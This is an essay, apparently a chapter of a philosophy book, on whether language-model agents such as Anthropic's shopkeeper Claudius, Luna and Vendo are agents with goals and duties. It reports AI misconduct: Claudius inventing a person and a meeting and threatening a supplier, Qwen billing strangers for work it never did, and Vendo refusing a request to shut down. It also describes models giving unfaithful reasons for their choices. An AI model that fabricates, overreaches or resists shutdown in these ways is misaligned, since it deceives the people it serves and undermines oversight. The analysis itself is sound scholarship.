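Anyone can give a language model a new goal by typing a sentence, which isn't possible with the CoinRun program once its training is over. A language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict how a text continues. Companies then train it further to follow instructions and hold conversations. It becomes a language-model agent when somebody connects it to tools and memory and gives it a task to pursue over many steps. In early 2025 the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, had one of Anthropic's Claude models run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

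### A month in charge of a fridge

The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad where customers paid. Anthropic's *Project Vend* prints part of the instructions for the model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. The instructions told the model that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. They also said that it was a digital agent and that people at Andon Labs would restock the machine for an hourly fee. The staff called this shopkeeper Claudius.

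Claudius could search the web, change the prices on the iPad and talk to customers on Slack, the office messaging service. It could also email wholesalers, though the wholesaler was secretly Andon Labs. A month of messages would not fit in its context window, the limited amount of text a language model can take in at once, so Claudius also had tools for writing and rereading notes on matters such as the shop's balance and expected cash flow.

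Some of its decisions were sensible. When a customer asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch goods. When an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others wanted one too, it started a line of "specialty metal items". It also refused orders for sensitive goods and requests for help making harmful substances.

Other decisions were bad. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and continued after a customer pointed this out. For a while it told people to send payments to an account it had made up. It quoted prices for metal cubes without finding out what they cost, and the shop's steepest loss came from buying a lot of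 cubes to sell for less than it had paid. Customers talked it into many discounts, and sometimes into giving things away.

The shop lost money, but that doesn't count against Claudius being an agent, since plenty of human shopkeepers go broke.

On 31 March, Claudius reported a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. No such person worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight, it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's home in the cartoon *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it sent a series of emails to Anthropic's security staff. Its notes then described a meeting with security that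 never took place, at which it was told that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. After that it stopped claiming to be a person. Anthropic does not know what set off the episode or how it ended.

### Better tools and bigger shops

A follow-up report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius now had software to track customers, a web browser, reminders, and an inventory list that always showed what it had paid for each item. One of the most useful changes was an instruction to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. The business spread to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

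Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second agent called Seymour Cash that ran on the same model. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages until morning about "eternal transcendence". People still had to stock the shelves and rescue the agents from customers who tricked them. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* talked their machine into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

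Andon Labs moved on to larger businesses. In San Francisco, it gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and the task of opening a profitable shop. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. By September 2026, $60,000 was left. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that another agent ordered 120 eggs for a café that had no stove. When the staff pointed this out, the agent suggested cooking the eggs in an oven, where they would probably have exploded.

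At the end of 2026, language-model agents can write software for hours without help, deal with suppliers, interview job applicants and keep a simple business going for months. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates a year of running a vending machine, the leading model, GPT-6 Astra, finished with an average of about $15,500 over five runs. Agents are much worse at building a profitable business from nothing in a few days. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three of the strongest models started fifteen real businesses, each with $1,000, 77 hours and no human help (Faisal 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The businesses made twelve sales in total and lost $2,742, and none made a profit.

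Few people could start a profitable company in 77 hours either, and taking over an existing business may be easier. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that monthly revenue rose by 127.7 per cent at one of the three businesses the agent runs, while at another it was still 3 per cent lower than when the business was bought.

### What was Claudius after?

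A shopkeeper can usually both make a profit and please customers by stocking what people want at a price they will pay. Discounts please customers but can reduce profit, and Claudius mostly chose to please the customer. Anthropic suspects that this came from the model's training to be helpful, and compares Claudius's approach to that of "a friend who just wants to be nice". If so, Claudius, like the program that ran past the coin, was pursuing a goal it had learned in training instead of the intended one.

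The Irn-Bru offer doesn't fit, because Claudius didn't order the drink, which would have both pleased the customer and made about $85. For much of that month, it seems to have had no stable goal beyond replying agreeably to the latest message. When an employee asked why it offered a 25 per cent staff discount although nearly all its customers were staff, it called this an excellent point and announced that it would get rid of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It did notice when stock was running low and order more, so it had some practical orientation, though less than a competent shopkeeper has.

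Later agents can be much more persistent. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven models each received $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. One of them, Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that the providers blocked it. It then switched to invoices, billing strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. The company cancelled the invoices at once. Qwen's conduct was badly wrong, but it kept the same end and found a new means when the old one failed, as we would expect of something with a goal.

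Most of the seven agents spent the majority of their time asleep, having told their computers to wake them later. One slept for more than 40 hours in a row. Staying idle can be a choice, so this doesn't show that the agents didn't want anything. GPT-6.2 Astra came first in Andon Labs' contest without selling anything, because it lost the least. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), it had concluded, more from pessimism than from data, that doing nothing would bring the highest profit. A shopkeeper who closes early because nobody is coming will open again if a coach full of tourists arrives. Similarly, we could test whether an idle agent has a goal by offering it an easy and certain sale.

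### What did it know?

Claudius gathered information well but had trouble retaining it, and the later agents have the same problem. One of Luna's employees arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan reports that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. The policy was still in Luna's files, just as the bank's lawyer still knew the reporting rule. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit.

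An agent's notes can also be wrong. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a trial in which about 25 journalists sent requests to an agent called Vendo. Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and then ordered everything the night before the deadline. Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, said the agent does very well with a single task but struggles with a hundred at once.

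These are failures of a capacity that the agents plainly have. A weather station lacks that capacity, so it never loses track of the weather and records rain by mistake, and it never responds to a request for chocolate milk by looking up a supplier. Often the remedy was to put the information where the model would see it. For example, Claudius was less likely to sell at a loss once its inventory list showed what each item had cost.

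Claudius's belief that it had a body, if it was a belief, is a stranger failure, because its instructions described it as a digital agent. But a man who thinks he is Napoleon can still pursue ordinary goals, such as buying food, and his false belief helps explain much of what he does. Claudius invented a visit to Evergreen Terrace, and then invented a meeting to explain why it had made up the visit. The episode is much better evidence that we shouldn't rely on what a language model tells us about itself than that Claudius wasn't an agent.

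### Choosing, and giving reasons

In the second phase, an engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Cash then cancelled the plan. The request was far from routine, since nobody had built the system to handle onions. The cancellation was a selective act by the working test, because the agents could have gone ahead and new information changed which option they chose.

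It is harder to say whether this was reasoned selection. Unlike a rat or a planning program, a language model can state considerations for and against what it does. But those may not be what moved it, just as Larry could have told us that he went to the barber for cream soda when that wasn't why he went. Claudius called the argument against discounts excellent, but the effect wore off in days.

Experimental evidence points to the same gap. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the right answer was always A. The models became more likely to choose A when it was wrong, and their justifications hardly ever mentioned the pattern. People do this too, and the models in that study are old. Still, the result means we should test a model's reasons as we tested the rat's, by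 changing the fact it cites and seeing whether its choice changes. Cash's cancellation does fairly well by this standard, because the plan stood until somebody mentioned the law.

### Using the abilities one has

The shop's accounts don't show whether Claudius was unable to work out a profitable price for a tungsten cube, or was able to and didn't. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, presents a way to distinguish these two cases. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities towards the goal it has been given.

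Their tasks involve stacking blocks in a simulated world, and they call for gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out a plan. For example, a model may have to measure blocks with an unreliable instrument before deciding which ones to use. It can get a better estimate by measuring each block several times and taking the average, but that is tedious. Everitt and colleagues first test the model on the separate parts of a task, to see how well it can do each one. From this they estimate how well it would do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully. Roughly:

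goal-directedness = (actual score − score from random choices) / (score with full use of abilities − score from random choices)

Suppose random choices would produce a tower 20 centimetres high, and the model's abilities should get it to 30. If it builds one of 26 centimetres, its goal-directedness is 0.6, because it gained 6 of the 10 extra centimetres it should have been able to add. A weaker model that could manage only 24 centimetres, and does, scores a perfect 1, so a less skilled model can be more goal-directed than a more skilled one.

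Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and found that most were not fully goal-directed. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and did not just reflect how well it performed. Telling the models to try harder, or giving them discouraging messages, had only a moderate effect.

This is a clever design, but a model can fall short even when it is trying. Someone who can juggle and can ride a unicycle may be unable to do both at once, and a model may likewise have every ability a task needs without being able to combine them. This could explain Vendo's trouble with simultaneous orders. The measure also covers only the goal the model was given, so the CoinRun program would score poorly on pursuing the coin, even though it was very good at going right.

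The models that Everitt and colleagues tested are now well behind the best ones, so their scores are a poor guide to agents at the end of 2026. Whether an agent uses the abilities it has is still an open question. For *CEO-BENCH*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) built a simulated company for agents to run for 500 days, because they think agents have become good at short, self-contained jobs but their ability to combine many skills is still largely untested.

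### A profile or a threshold

Results like these make it hard to give a yes-or-no answer to whether Claudius is an agent. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Leonard Dung suggests instead describing a system by an agency profile, which records how far it has each of five properties: goal-directedness, autonomy, and the abilities to affect the world directly, plan for the long term, and act for reasons.

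The profile is useful because the five can vary independently. Between its first and second phases, Claudius got better at pursuing profit but also had to follow more procedures and answer to a boss, so it was arguably less autonomous. The CoinRun program needs no supervision, but it can affect nothing outside its game. Calling either one "more of an agent" would hide these differences.

But some questions need a yes or no answer. If only agents can owe us anything, we have to decide whether Claudius is an agent, and a profile with five entries doesn't give us a cutoff. Others have therefore looked for minimum criteria. One natural candidate is that an agent must carry some state from one act to the next, so that what it does now can depend on what it did and learned before.

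A language model by itself fails this test. It generates each piece of text from the preceding text, and a conversation leaves the model unchanged. Elija Perrier and Michael Timothy Bennett make this one of their main criticisms in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025). They argue that such systems remain stateless even when engineers add a memory, and that this makes it doubtful whether a single, lasting agent exists.

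One reply is that Claudius did have a state, in its notes. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of a person's memory. Their character Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to know. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, where someone else would remember it. It would be odd to say that Otto isn't an agent, or that he becomes a new one each time he opens the notebook.

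Otto's notebook counts as part of his memory because he always carries it and routinely consults it. Claudius and Luna used their notes less reliably. This weakness is a matter of degree, and engineers can reduce it, as the second phase showed. A criterion can reasonably exclude a bare language model, but that is no reason to exclude every system built around one, because it shouldn't matter whether a memory is stored in a network's connections or as words in a file.

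### The model, the character or the whole system

If there was an agent in Anthropic's lunchroom, there are reasons to doubt that it was the model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Copies of that model were also answering thousands of other people's questions at the time, and those copies had no goals concerning the shop. If the model were the shopkeeper, it would also have been its own boss, because Claudius and its boss, Seymour Cash, ran on the same model. Yet Claudius asked for lenient treatment of customers, and Seymour Cash could refuse it.

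Perhaps the agent was the character that the model played. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds recommend thinking of chatbots this way in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They imagine a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot says it has thought of an object. If we ask it to reveal the object, it names something that fits its earlier answers. If we go back and ask again, it may name something else that fits equally well. So the model need not have had any particular object in mind, even though it was playing a character who did.

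This helps explain the blue blazer. The character wore one, though nothing in the office did, just as Robin Hood lives in a forest though the actor playing him lives in a flat. But a character can't order a real tungsten cube or lose real money on it. The order and the loss happened in the world, so something in the world must have produced them.

The best candidate for the agent is the whole system, meaning the model with its instructions, notes and tools. The instructions set its goal, the notes held some of its information, and it acted through the tools. Without the instructions, the model would not have been a shopkeeper. The system can also outlast its model, as it did when Anthropic replaced Sonnet 3.7 with newer models and the shop kept running. An admissions committee similarly survives the retirement of a member. But a new model takes over all of the system's thinking at once, so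 there may be no useful answer to whether it was still the same Claudius.

We also have to decide how many people to include. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that the agents running its vending machines make all the business decisions. But when Luna dismissed the employee who had been late, people at Andon Labs prompted the review, checked the recommendation and carried it out. To work out who decided, we could ask what they would have done if Luna had recommended keeping him. If they would have kept him, the decision was Luna's. If they would have dismissed him anyway, they made the decision and Luna's recommendation didn't change the outcome. One of Luna's clerks said in a magazine interview quoted by Slashdot that it was almost as if he ran the store, with an AI that had a checklist.

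### Purposes set by others

A common objection is that none of this matters, because a machine only carries out purposes people have given it. Claudius tried to make a profit, to the extent that it did, because someone instructed it to. On this view, Anthropic and Andon Labs were running the shop with an elaborate tool.

Companies also get their purposes from other people. Founders write down what a company is for before it has done anything, and most of its employees have no say in it. If Gulf Oil could join a cartel to make money, it seems unfair to deny that Claudius could raise the price of citrus fruit to make money, just because someone else gave it that goal.

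The comparison answers the objection in its simple form, because whether something acts on a goal is a separate question from where the goal came from. Nobody at Anthropic chose the two suppliers of Dutch goods, and Claudius, unlike the hollow robot, usually had no operator directing each step.

Claudius also did more than carry out other people's purposes. Unlike a hammer, it behaved in ways its makers did not expect. The only people at Anthropic who wanted it to give away tungsten cubes were those who got one. Its eagerness to please came from training that Anthropic had designed for conversations, not for setting prices.

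The comparison with companies has limits. A company's shareholders can change its purpose under its own rules, for example by voting to sell the oil wells and build wind farms. Claudius had no procedure for rewriting the instruction to make a profit, and if it had drifted into charity work, the staff would have corrected it. A company is also made of people who have purposes of their own and can object to the company's. The example of companies therefore shows that something with a borrowed purpose can act intentionally, but not that a machine with a borrowed purpose has everything a company has.

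### Could it owe anyone anything?

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, Christian List compares AI systems with companies and other organised groups. Both are non-human, pursue goals and make a difference to the social world. He argues that if we accept that a company can be a responsible agent when it has moral understanding, knowledge and control, we should accept the same of an AI system. He does not say that existing systems meet this standard. He recommends that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems function as moral agents or somebody else has agreed to take on the liability.

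Andon Labs has in effect chosen the second course. It formally employs everyone who works in Luna's shop and guarantees their pay, so nobody's livelihood depends on Luna's judgement alone. This seems wise, because when a member of staff told Claudius that people were stealing from the fridge, it tried to hire him as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

Toni Erskine sets a stricter requirement in her later work on AI, arguing that a machine would have to be able to reflect on and revise its own aims before it could bear duties. Claudius often revised its methods. It took up pre-orders when a customer suggested them, and it dropped the onion contract. But there is no sign that it ever reflected on whether making a profit was worthwhile.

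When a journalist asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand control back to a human, it refused. Petersson wondered whether AI systems might one day develop an instinct for self-preservation, but a simpler explanation is that Vendo refused requests that fell outside its job. It had also refused to buy firearms, marijuana and edible insects, and had turned down a forged letter on hotel notepaper. We would have better evidence that Vendo had an aim of its own if it had given up sales to stay switched on.

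Erskine's demand may be too strict. A soldier who has never questioned the army's aims still has a duty not to shoot prisoners. To have that duty, he only needs to be able to understand the prohibition and keep to it, whatever his other aims. Some language-model agents can do part of this. Claudius refused orders for harmful goods despite instructions to make money, and Cash cancelled an illegal contract when it learned of the law.

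They are much weaker at changing after they have done harm, which French called responsive adjustment. Claudius went back to its discounts within a few days. The shop later improved largely because Anthropic and Andon Labs had installed a better model and written better procedures. The companies, not Claudius, responded to the mistakes, which is a good reason to hold them responsible for the shop.

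In 1986, Onora O'Neill doubted that machines could be agents of the relevant kind. She remarked that artificial intelligences, unlike people and states, could not rely on social institutions to make up for their limits. Taken at face value, the remark is now out of date. The agents in Andon Labs' contest had American bank accounts, debit cards and a service for taking payments. Claudius learned about the law on onions from a colleague, as most of us learn about obscure laws.

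O'Neill is still right about a related point, because Luna uses institutions such as leases and employment without holding a position in them. Andon Labs signed the lease on the shop and is the legal employer of the staff, so Luna can't be sued for the rent. But this is a fact about the law, and a legislature could change it without any change in Luna's intelligence.

Pettit claimed in 2014 that no robot passes judgement on propositions. A robot that picks up spoons has states that work as beliefs, but it never considers whether a statement is true. That was a fair description of the robots of the time. The claim is hard to defend for Cash, which accepted the statement that a contract was illegal and acted accordingly, or for Luna, which reviewed an employee's record and concluded that he should be dismissed.

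A defender of Pettit could say that judging also requires being ready to stand by what one has said. Claudius announced the end of discounts, then offered them again, and suffered no loss that would have made it keep its word the next time. The customers, who had been asking for discounts all along, would have been foolish to rely on the announcement.
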